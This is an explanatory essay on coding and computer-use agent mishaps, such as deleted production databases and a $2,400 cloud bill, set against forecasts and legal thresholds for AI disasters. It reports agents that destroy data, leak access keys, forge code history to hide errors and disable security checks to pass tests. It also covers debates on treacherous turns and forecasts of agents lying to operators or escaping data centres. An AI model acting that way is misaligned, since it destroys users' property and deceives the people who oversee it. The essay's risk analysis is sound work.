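# Mishaps of Coding and Computer-Use Agents Compared with Forecasts of Early AI Disasters

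## Coding and computer-use agents, and how a mistake becomes a loss

AI agents have deleted live databases, wiped personal files and spent money without authorisation. Forecasters disagreed over whether early agents would merely be clumsy or would soon cause a disaster. The question is which forecast the mishaps so far support.

An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. A *coding agent* edits files, runs commands and changes servers or cloud services. A *computer-use agent* operates a browser or desktop by clicking and typing. Older coding assistants only proposed a line or a function, and a developer decided whether to keep it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, regard the move from suggesting changes to making them as the main source of the failures they study, because a model's error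 can now alter code, settings or servers before anyone has reviewed it.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Bolin (2026), who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how Codex turns that text into actions. The user types a task. The program around the model adds standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the machine, and sends everything to the model as a prompt. The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a *tool call*, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

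Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. The user specified none of these steps, and the model chooses each one based on the result of the last. This makes the agent useful, but it also means the user can't know in advance which commands it will run.

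The model only requests an action and ordinary software performs it, so the software can refuse the request or ask a person first. A rule in the prompt doesn't make the software do either, because it is only text that the model reads. The rule can also be lost when a conversation grows too long for the model. Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on can disappear. So a user who types "change nothing without asking" has much weaker protection than one who gives the agent an account with no right to change anything. Here, *permissions* means what an agent's accounts, keys and confirmation rules allow it to do, whatever its instructions.

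### What agents can touch

When a developer starts Claude Code in a folder, it can access the files there and, through the terminal, use "any command you could run", in Anthropic's words. For many developers, that includes commands that create and destroy cloud servers. Extensions add outside services, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call tools that other parties publish. Limits that the user thinks apply to every tool may not apply to these extensions. Codex has a sandbox that restricts which files and network connections a command can use, but Bolin notes that it covers only the agent's own command tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

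A computer-use agent tends to have less power over servers than a coding agent does, and more over a person's accounts. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots. Each dot browses the web on its own remote computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot can, with the user's permission, sign in to websites with saved passwords and pay for purchases, though the user confirms every payment. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that dots connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack, and that users can watch running tasks and stop them.

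An agent's *reach* is the total value of what its permissions let it damage. Reach has little to do with how clever the agent is. A weak model with the owner's password to the company database has far more reach than a brilliant one confined to an empty folder with no network connection.

### How use grew

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), a yearly survey from the largest site for storing and sharing code, reports record activity as developers build with agents. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that somebody can review before it goes in. Developers and agents together completed 1.3 billion of these in the year to September 2026, more than three times as many as two years earlier, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese trade-press summary of the survey. Agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, or about 110 million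 that month, as Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* also reports. Among monthly users of Copilot, GitHub's own assistant, the share using agent features rose from 35% to 55% in a year.

Codex grew even faster. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth of them were office workers other than developers. In August the head of Codex gave a figure of 20 million, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). That figure may include a sister product for office work, so the growth of the coding agent alone is less certain. Dots started on OpenAI's more expensive plans and reached the $20-a-month plan in December.

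All of these figures come from companies that sell agents, and none is a count of *sessions*, meaning separate tasks that somebody hands to an agent. They also combine work with very different levels of risk. An agent that only proposes a change to shared code usually puts little at risk, because the site keeps the older versions of every file. The sessions that matter for disasters are those in which an agent can act directly on a live system, and growth in pull requests is at best a rough guide to their number.

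### Production, keys, confirmation and backups

A company that runs a website or an app usually keeps more than one copy of it. The *production system* is the live copy that customers depend on. A *staging* copy looks the same but holds test data, and developers try out changes there first. If somebody deletes the staging database, the team might lose an afternoon rebuilding it, but deleting the production database removes customers' orders. The same command can do either, because a setting in another file often determines which database it acts on.

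In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a version of the situation offline to test how much the outcome depended on the project's configuration. Agents were given a bug to fix in a project whose automated tests used the production database. Agents built on current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions simply by running the tests, which is about the most routine thing a coding agent does. In a control project that differed only in a few lines of configuration, which made the tests use a temporary database, the rows survived all 15 sessions.

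An *access key* is a long string of characters that a program sends instead of a password. The server checks the key and permits any action the key covers. It generally can't tell whether a careful engineer or an agent sent the request. Developers often leave keys in files on their own machines, where an agent that can read the files can find them. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent trying to get past an error read a local file and sent production keys to an outside service's logs. Careful teams issue keys with narrow permissions, such as one that can read a database but not delete from it, though this takes work and slows people down.

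Confirmation prompts require a person to approve a model's request before it is carried out. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program asks before every file edit and every command. A looser mode allows edits and common file operations without asking. Recent versions start in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, also without asking anyone. The looser modes are attractive because approving one harmless command after another is tedious. After approving fifty in a row, a person may well approve the next without reading it, so a confirmation prompt may still provide less protection than it seems to.

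A company can restore lost data from backups, but only as it stood at the last copy, and its service may be down for customers during the restoration. The coding agent Claude Code does something similar on a smaller scale, saving each file before editing it so that the user can go back, but Anthropic states that this cannot cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. Backups also have to be kept where whatever destroyed the original cannot reach them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. According to that report, the backups did not help because the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backup store.

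### From task to loss

A mishap has five stages. Somebody sets a task, the agent takes a mistaken action, the agent's permissions determine what that action affects, somebody repairs some of the damage, and somebody may or may not report what happened.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an anonymised case in which nearly all the conditions for a loss were present. Three developers on one team had turned off confirmation for each command because the interruptions slowed the work. Their machines also held credentials that gave access to production databases. While debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE, the command that deletes an entire table, against production systems. Both were temporary tables that the developer had recently made and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and did not treat the commands as security incidents. If either agent had picked the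 wrong table, there would have been no confirmation prompt or restricted key to stop the deletion.

The first four links can be written as a formula for the expected loss:

**yearly loss = number of sessions × chance of a destructive mistake × value within reach × share not recovered**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents run 100 million sessions a year, one in a million ends in a destructive mistake, each agent can reach $50,000 worth of data, and backups restore 90% of it. That makes 100 events a year at $5,000 each, or $500,000 in all. With ten times as many sessions, the yearly loss rises to $5 million, but each event still costs $5,000. Now suppose the number of sessions stays the same, but one agent has access to $2 billion worth of systems with no usable backup. If a forecast or a law counts an event as a disaster when losses exceed $1 billion, a single mistake by that agent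 could pass this disaster threshold.

So the first two factors determine how many events there are, and only the last two determine how large a single event is. In a comparison with forecasts, a long list of small mishaps therefore shows that sessions are numerous, mistakes are common, or both. It is much weaker evidence of how large the worst event could be, which depends on how much the most exposed agents can reach and whether anyone could recover what was lost.

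The formula is a simplification, and in some places it could mislead:

- Value within reach is a ceiling. Many mistakes destroy only part of what the agent could have destroyed. On the other side, a full restore still leaves the cost of the outage and of the staff's hours, and these belong in the share not recovered.
- Multiplying averages works only if the factors are unrelated. They may well not be. The developers who had switched off confirmation were the same ones whose machines held production credentials, and if that pattern is common the true loss is higher than the averages suggest.
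- More sessions mean more chances that one of them combines a mistake with an exceptional reach. Growth in use can therefore bring a large event closer even though it does not make the event larger.
- If many agents made the same mistake at the same time, people would count the result as one event, and then the number of sessions would affect its size after all. Agents that share a model could plausibly fail together. In @IT's summary no single model handled as much as a quarter of the Copilot requests for which developers had picked a model, which limits this somewhat, though a quarter of the requests would still be a lot of agents.

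Reporting, the fifth link, is not in the formula because it mostly affects what outsiders know. It can also affect the loss when damage builds up over time. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who learned from a $2,400 bill that an agent had set up an oversized cloud database six months earlier. A warning on the first day would have prevented nearly all of that charge.

### What counts as a mishap

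A *mishap* here is an unwanted consequence of an agent's own action that no person intended and no attacker caused. This is close to what Al Hasan and Biswas call a failure of operational safety, meaning unintended harm during benign use. The definition excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email for the agent to follow, and cases where a person tells an agent to do harm. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in the collection of Wang and colleagues, 62 had no attacker, so excluding attacks removes only 10. These incidents all reached the public, so the proportion among all incidents could be different.

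The harm must also have happened to somebody. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, count harm as realised only when a real party suffered a real consequence. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented a customer who lost any, so the registry lists the case as a demonstration. (It would fall outside the definition of a mishap anyway, since the email stands in for an attacker.)

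The requirement that the agent itself acted excludes cases in which a person follows a chatbot's bad advice. It sometimes also excludes incidents that news stories blame on an agent. One story said an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues checked reports against more detailed sources and found that the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error. A case still counts if human carelessness earlier on made the agent's mistake possible. Somebody nearly always granted the permissions, left the key in the file or pointed the tests at the live database, so excluding such cases would leave almost nothing to study.

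## What was forecast: clumsy agents or early disasters

Predicting that AI agents will be unreliable is different from predicting that they will be harmless. Unreliability makes destructive mistakes more frequent, and the harm from each mistake depends on what the agent can access and how fully the damage can be undone.

A *clumsy-agent forecast* is a prediction that early agents will both fail often and do little harm. An *early-disaster forecast* is a prediction that AI has a substantial chance of causing an event above some disaster threshold within a few years. The two aren't strict opposites, since a clumsy agent could cause the disaster. On a close reading, some of the best-known predictions of clumsy agents are only about reliability.

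### Agents that bungle their tasks

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues, is a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. In its section on mid-2025, titled "Stumbling Agents", companies advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's spending. The agents check with the user before buying anything. They look impressive in selected examples but are unreliable in practice, and social media fills with stories of tasks "bungled in some particularly hilarious way". Coding agents do better, making substantial changes on their own and sometimes saving days of work. Even so, the leading agent of early 2026 resembles "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

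Kokotajlo and Alexander never state that such agents are harmless. A reader has to infer it from the comic tone and the lack of any costly agent accident in the story's account of 2025 and 2026. The closest they come to stating it is a line about late 2025, when models in real use no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Their examples of extreme incidents are both chatbot conversations (Google's Gemini telling a user to die, and the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney), so the line doesn't cover deleted data or lost money. They attach no probability to the passage, although they consider their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest. The clumsy phase is short. In the later part of the scenario, agents grow far more capable within about a year, and in the darker of two endings AI takes over the world.

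Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, expected the phase to last much longer. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published in January 2025, he predicted with high confidence that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". His reason, given in *AI agents hype versus reality redux* (2025), was that agents inherit language models' tendency to hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods, and that nobody has a principled fix. When AI 2027 appeared, he accepted its passage on stumbling agents but doubted that the errors would go away within months, as the scenario requires. He thought agents would more likely spend years as demonstrations that still needed debugging (*The “AI 2027” Scenario*).

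Marcus still thought AI could be dangerous. In his January 2025 list, he predicted with low confidence a large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important causal role, and in his reply to AI 2027 he warned that people with bad intentions could use better AI to cause mayhem. Both worries involve human attackers, so neither is a forecast of mishaps. He also predicted, with medium confidence, that companies would stay tentative about using AI in production at scale. This prediction is more relevant to mishaps, because agents would have had access to less if companies had stayed tentative. His later list, *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, has no forecast about agents or harm from them.

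Taylor Lunt, a programmer, wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) as a reply to AI 2027. The first prediction is that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, beyond the hype-driven scares that people already had in 2025. Lunt also expected models to keep making mistakes that a five-year-old would never make, because in Lunt's view their current design is badly suited to deep thinking, the unconscious search that produces a new idea or a good joke. Lunt argues that language models keep improving only at shallow thinking, which is recall plus step-by-step processing.

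That argument, if right, explains why AI would not take over by 2027. It doesn't explain why a shallow thinker with the password to a live database would be safe, since deleting a table takes no deep thought. Lunt's prediction that AI would have no meaningful control over the day-to-day running of companies better supports the forecast, because it implies that AI's reach would be limited. But Lunt also predicted that agents would stay on task much longer without supervision, which would plausibly extend that reach. Lunt gave no probabilities and called the predictions guesswork. Lunt also didn't define "scary", so an outage costing $500 million might or might not refute the forecast.

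In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the year, with probabilities, on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She thought it about 80% likely that by the end of 2026 an AI could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, including tracking replies and ordering the right food within a budget. She put the chance at about 20% for a wedding with 100 guests. In a follow-up that August, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she still expected poor reliability and judgement to badly hurt agents' performance on a project the size of a wedding.

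At the other extreme, she gave 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control during 2026, meaning AI systems that no person or organisation controls and that could withstand even a coordinated effort by the US military to destroy them. Overall, she expected that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen. She gave no odds for outcomes between the failed wedding and this loss of control, a range that includes nearly everything a $1 billion disaster threshold is meant to cover. Her 0.5% is therefore no evidence that she thought a billion-dollar accident unlikely.

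### Would a weak AI give itself away?

An older debate concerns a different kind of failure. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI with aims its makers would not want cooperates while it is weak, to avoid correction, and acts on those aims once it is strong enough to win. People could then learn very little from a weak AI's good behaviour about how it would behave later.

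The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought this possible but saw no special reason to expect it. He is associated with the contrary idea of the *sordid stumble*, in which an AI with bad aims would show them through crude, failed attempts before it became skilled enough to hide them. People would then get at least one warning, and probably several. He also thought researchers could study the question directly by finding out under what conditions systems below human level turn on the people they work for.

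The disagreement is largely about how much time passes between an AI acquiring a reason to deceive people and becoming good at it. A gap of years should produce many failed attempts, while a gap of a few days might produce none. One objection to the forecast of early failures is that a weak AI might see no workable way to escape human control. It would then serve people sincerely, because nothing else would benefit it, and there would be no failed attempts to notice until it was far more capable.

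Most of these mishaps would not be stumbles in this sense. When an agent wipes a live database because a settings file pointed the tests at it, the deletion gives no sign of a hidden aim. A sordid stumble would look more like an agent getting caught trying to get around its restrictions. So a large number of accidental deletions supports the claim that agents are clumsy, but not Goertzel's view over Bostrom's.

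Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, expected AI agents to stumble. Responding to AI 2027 in April 2025, he agreed fully with its account of mid-2025 but expected the period after that to be more chaotic than the scenario depicts, with more rogue agents. In the path he considered most plausible, by about August 2027 several advanced agents would have tried to escape their data centres, lied to their operators or fallen for traps set by researchers. He thought hardly anyone outside AI safety research would care. He also expected other, rather hapless agents to be loose on the internet by then, earning money mostly through flattery and begging.

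Harms's forecast is hard to classify as either a clumsy-agent or an early-disaster forecast. Its agents are rogue but still mostly comic, and he did not estimate the probability or the dollar cost of the damage they would do. He feared what would come afterwards, and gave 2028 as the single most likely year for humans to lose control completely.

### Odds on an early disaster

The early-disaster forecasts come mainly from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities and the site publishes the median. On Manifold, users bet play money and the market price serves as the probability. Anyone can take part on either site, and often only a small number of people contribute to a forecast.

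In May 2023, Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B* whether, by the end of 2024, a major economy would suffer such a disaster and most observers would blame a cyberattack by AI. The 84 forecasters put the probability at 1%.

Forecasters gave far higher odds of accidents over a longer period. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage, in 2021 dollars. In about January 2025 the median of 135 forecasters was 75%. The mean was 64%, so some forecasts must have been much lower. A companion question, with the threshold at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, had a median of 25% from 36 forecasters. By October 2025 Metaculus showed 80% for the smaller disaster, from 141 forecasters, and 40% for the larger one, from 41.

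Any event that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so the October figures imply that if a malfunction causes a disaster by 2032, there is a 50% chance that at least one such disaster reaches 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. That chance is surprisingly high. It may partly reflect that different groups answered the two questions, since the people who answered the more extreme one could well be more worried.

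A forecast for 2032 doesn't directly give a figure for 2026. If the yearly chance *h* is constant, the chance of at least one event in *t* years is

**P = 1 − (1 − h)^t**

From October 2025 to the end of 2031 is about 6.2 years. If P is 80%, the yearly chance is about 23%, and the chance by the end of 2026 is a little over a quarter. The yearly figure is probably too high for the first years, since most forecasters presumably expected the risk to grow as people hand more work to AI.

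Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* or 100 lost lives doesn't need this conversion, because people bet on each year separately. In July 2025, with 70 traders, the odds stood as follows:

| Disaster by the end of | Odds | Implied chance in that year, if none came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 15% |
| 2026 | 34% | 22% |
| 2027 | 45% | 17% |
| 2028 | 53% | 15% |
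| 2029 | 55% | 4% |
| 2030 | 71% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the odds, and its figure for 2026 is very close to the Metaculus one. In the later rows, 2030 appears eight or nine times as dangerous as 2029, which is hard to explain. Probably few people had bothered to trade on those years, so no single number should be given much weight. A separate Manifold series on deaths before 2029 had a clearer error of this sort. At one point traders put 10,000 deaths at 56% and 1,000 deaths at 55%, though the higher toll can't be more likely than the lower one.

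Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers only 2026 and has a lower threshold, $100 million in damages. In May 2026 it stood at 25%, with 26 traders. One trader found it hard to imagine such an incident unless the AI could also install itself permanently on unsecured servers. The rules require much less, since they define loss of control to include an AI operating in ways its developers did not intend, which could describe a coding agent that deletes the wrong thing.

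The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked in 2024 how many thousand deaths, or how many billion dollars of damage, an AI system would cause within three days. He noted that people generally did not put AI in charge of anything where it could do catastrophic damage, but that this might change. A copy of the question with a 2027 deadline, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, put 64% on the lowest bracket, below 100 deaths or $100 million, and about 15% on more than 1,000 deaths or $1 billion. Only three people had traded, so these odds are little more than their opinions.

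Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, is the closest thing to an expert panel. It estimated the chances of possible precursors of existential risk, which are far more serious than a wiped database. In October 2024, members' estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%, and the group's combined estimate was 9.7%. One member admitted to wavering between 0.2% and 20%. Another cited the Metaculus odds on 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, so the panel is not fully independent of the forecasting websites.

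### What the questions would count

None of these questions is specifically about coding or computer-use agents. A crash by an AI pilot or a faulty AI-designed building could settle the $1 billion question on Manifold. Its rules require a single event, so a thousand mishaps costing $1 million each would not count. They also exclude ordinary software bugs, simple single-purpose models and swings in share prices. The $100 million market, by contrast, counts economic harm from market disruptions. Its rules are labeled as AI-written, which may explain some of their vagueness.

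The rules differ most over what happens when people share the blame:

| Question | A person ordered the harm | People were careless |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI malfunction before 2032 | Does not count | Does not count if negligence caused the disaster |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | Counts if the AI worked out the details | The rules don't address this |
| Manifold, over $100 million in 2026 | Misuse does not count | The rules don't address this |
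| Manifold, Carlini's question | The rules don't address this | A person who reviews and approves the work takes the blame |

Human review matters for the $1 billion market too. A trader there suggested that a chatbot might have written the faulty CrowdStrike update, which crashed computers around the world in July 2024. The market's creator replied on Manifold that he would hesitate to blame the AI if a person had reviewed, edited and submitted the code. He would cancel the bets on any year that had only borderline cases. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* has a stricter rule, which excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Its eight traders put the chance of such an event before 2030 at 3%.

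Suppose a developer gives a coding agent an unrestricted key and switches off confirmation, and the agent deletes a payment company's records and backups, causing $1.5 billion in direct damage. This would probably count for the $1 billion market on Manifold, because the agent's action directly caused the loss. It probably would not count on Metaculus, where the malfunction question treats a failure to monitor the AI properly as human negligence. The loss-of-control market excludes systems operating as designed, and it is debatable whether that describes an agent that ran a command it had permission to run. Carlini's wording suggests the AI is responsible, because nobody reviewed the deletion, but he also suggests asking who is legally at fault, and a court would presumably hold the company responsible.

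Someone's carelessness contributed to nearly every known mishap, so a strict reading of the Metaculus rule would exclude almost any large one. Manifold's $1 billion market has no such rule and also counts cyberattacks led by an AI. Its odds should therefore have been clearly higher, but the two forecasts implied almost the same risk for 2026. Perhaps the Metaculus forecasters expected a lenient reading of the rule. It seems at least as likely that many people on both sites responded to the question's title and gave little thought to the detailed rules.

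## Scales for comparing a deleted database with a disaster

Most of the forecasting questions have thresholds of $1 billion or more, and the lowest is $100 million. Engineers who study agent failures use equally strong words for much smaller losses. Al Hasan and Biswas call coding-agent failures "often severe", and wasting $2,400 is enough for the top grade on their scale. OpenAI defines severe harm in its policy on dangerous AI capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar amounts behind these two uses of "severe" differ by a factor of nearly a hundred million, so comparing mishaps with forecasts requires a common unit.

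### How engineers grade a failure

Al Hasan and Biswas graded 547 failures that users of coding tools had reported. They modelled their five grades on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in software, and considered both the damage and the work of repairing it.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code, or wasting $2,400 on cloud services |
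| 4, high | Severe but recoverable, with extensive manual repair | Forging a history of code changes to hide errors |
| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Disabling security code to get past failing tests |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Restructuring code for no good reason |
| 1, negligible | No immediate effect on operation | Trivial matters of style |

They put 326 of the failures, about 60%, in the top two grades.

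The scale is a sensible way to decide which failures to fix first. In the deleted-code case, a developer lost 3,421 lines and 23 days of work, a heavy loss for one person. At an assumed $800 per day of developer time, the loss comes to about $18,000. But the scale has no grade above 5, so a $2,400 bill and a $2.4 billion loss would both be rated critical.

The grades also combine the size of a loss with whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose an agent brings down a bank's systems for a day at a cost of $50 million, and engineers then restore everything by hand. On a literal reading this is grade 4, below the cloud bill. A rater could give it a 5 because the $50 million is gone for good, but the bill's grade is debatable too, since a cloud provider might refund it. The 60% figure is good evidence that the reported failures caused their victims real trouble, but almost no evidence of how much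 they cost.

### Public definitions without numbers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has proposed definitions that governments can share. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, distinguish the following:

- An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.
- An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. A company's financial losses count as harm to property.
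- A *serious AI incident* involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
- An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

None of these definitions includes a dollar figure. Perset and Aranda expect each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. A single death is enough, but whether a deleted database qualifies depends on what a government regards as serious harm to property.

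The European Union's AI Act, in the version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, also defines a *serious incident* without specifying an amount of money. Like the OECD's definition, it covers a death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It is broader than the OECD's on rights because it includes any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

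The OECD also runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* concerns a company that makes software for rental businesses. An automatic classifier labelled the deletion an AI incident because it had harmed property and communities that relied on the service. The OECD warns that such entries are not its official view. The label separates the deletion from events that harmed nobody, but the $2,400 bill would presumably get the same label.

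### Disaster thresholds in law and company policy

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Property can be intangible, so data could plausibly count.

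New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds in almost the same words. It was signed on 27 March 2026 (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Earlier versions of both states' bills set a higher casualty threshold. It was more than 100 people in a previous draft of SB 53 (California State Assembly analysis) and 100 or more in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 (Transparency Coalition, *Guide to the RAISE Act*, 2025). The $1 billion figure stayed the same.

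A loss above $1 billion isn't enough on its own, however. In both laws the model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

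The most typical kind of coding-agent mishap would probably fall outside both laws, however much it cost. In the earlier example, a coding agent deletes a payment company's records and backups, causing $1.5 billion in damage. The agent helped nobody build a weapon, an accidental deletion is not a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, and destroying data is not theft. A lawyer could argue that the agent evaded its user's control if the user had told it to leave the database alone, but that argument looks weak if the agent simply used a key that somebody had given it. The dollar figure in the laws is therefore useful for comparison, but their definitions are a poor test of whether an accident was a disaster.

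Developers must report *critical safety incidents* within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and any death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a frontier model. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

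OpenAI now has two thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company complies with such laws, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Under that framework, an accident costing $5 billion would not count as "severe harm". OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. The threshold could change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports.

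### One scale for both

The losses at issue run from a few thousand dollars to hundreds of billions. On an ordinary chart that reached $1 billion, every known cloud bill would be invisible. A logarithmic scale solves this by giving each tenfold increase the same amount of space. The level of a loss is

**L = log₁₀(loss in dollars)**

so $1,000 is level 3, $1 million is level 6 and $1 billion is level 9. A bill of $2,400 is at level 3.4. The gap between the bill and a $1 billion disaster is 9 − 3.4 = 5.6 levels, and dividing $1 billion by $2,400 gives about 417,000. A mishap can therefore get an engineer's highest grade and still lie more than five powers of ten below a disaster.

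Small errors in an estimate have little effect on this scale. If the deleted code were worth twice the estimated $18,000, its level would rise by only 0.3. Metaculus states its thresholds in 2021 dollars, and even 20% inflation since then would move them by less than 0.1.

In the table below, a dash means that there is no fixed figure or requirement.

| Mishap or threshold | Loss | Level | Deaths | People affected | Reversibility |
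|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary tables deleted in production, *The Vulnerability With No CVE* | $0 | – | 0 | None | Nothing of value to restore |
| Oversized cloud database, Al Hasan and Biswas | $2,400 | 3.4 | 0 | One developer | Rated irreversible; a refund is conceivable |
| 3,421 lines of code deleted, Al Hasan and Biswas | About $18,000 (estimate) | 4.3 | 0 | At least one developer | Rated irreversible |
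| Serious incident, Perset and Aranda | – | – | 1 is enough | – | Must be irreversible if the harm is to infrastructure |
| Disaster, Perset and Aranda | – | – | – | A community or society | – |
| Catastrophic risk, California and New York | Over $1 billion | 9 | Over 50, including serious injuries | – | – |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | $1 billion | 9 | 100 | – | – |
| Metaculus, smaller disaster | $1 billion | 9 | 100 | – | – |
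| Metaculus, larger disaster | $200 billion | 11.3 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Severe harm, OpenAI | Hundreds of billions | 11.3 or more | Thousands, including grave injuries | – | Immediate, or impossible to remedy |

The reversibility entry in the last row comes from OpenAI's criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely, not from its definition of severe harm. The deleted code and the legal thresholds are nearly five levels apart, and larger mishaps would fall between them.

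### Turning deaths into dollars

Manifold's $1 billion question counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths reach the threshold. The smaller Metaculus disaster implies the same rate, since it pairs 100 deaths with $1 billion. The larger one pairs 1,000 deaths with $200 billion, or $200 million per death. In California and New York the rate is about $20 million per person, and a serious injury counts as much as a death. Probably nobody meant these ratios as estimates of what a life is worth. Anyone who converts deaths into money should still state the rate, because the choice can move an event by more than one level.

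The scales also differ in whether they combine deaths and property damage. Manifold's rule adds them together, while the two states test them separately. Suppose an accident kills 40 people, seriously injures nobody else and destroys $700 million of property. Manifold's rule counts the deaths as $400 million, so the total is $1.1 billion, which is enough to qualify. In California the same accident falls short on both tests. An accident that kills 60 people and damages nothing would exceed California's limit of 50, but it would not qualify on Manifold because it comes to only $600 million.

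Deleting an app's database will nearly always cause no deaths, but disabling the software of a hospital or an emergency call centre might cause some. Those deaths would probably be indirect, and doctors might struggle to say which patients would otherwise have lived. Perset and Aranda's definition includes indirect harm, California requires a material contribution, and Manifold counts only direct damage. The same outage could therefore be a disaster under one rule and not another, even if everyone agreed on the facts. Listing deaths in a separate column at least makes that disagreement visible.

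### What the money column leaves out

Privacy is the clearest omission. Al Hasan and Biswas found leaks of secrets or other sensitive data in 44 of their 547 failures. A leaked access key may cost nothing if its owner replaces it before anybody uses it. Leaked medical records are worse because nobody can make them private again, yet the patients may have no financial loss to report. A leak of a million records could therefore rank at the bottom of the scale for money and near the top of the scale for people affected.

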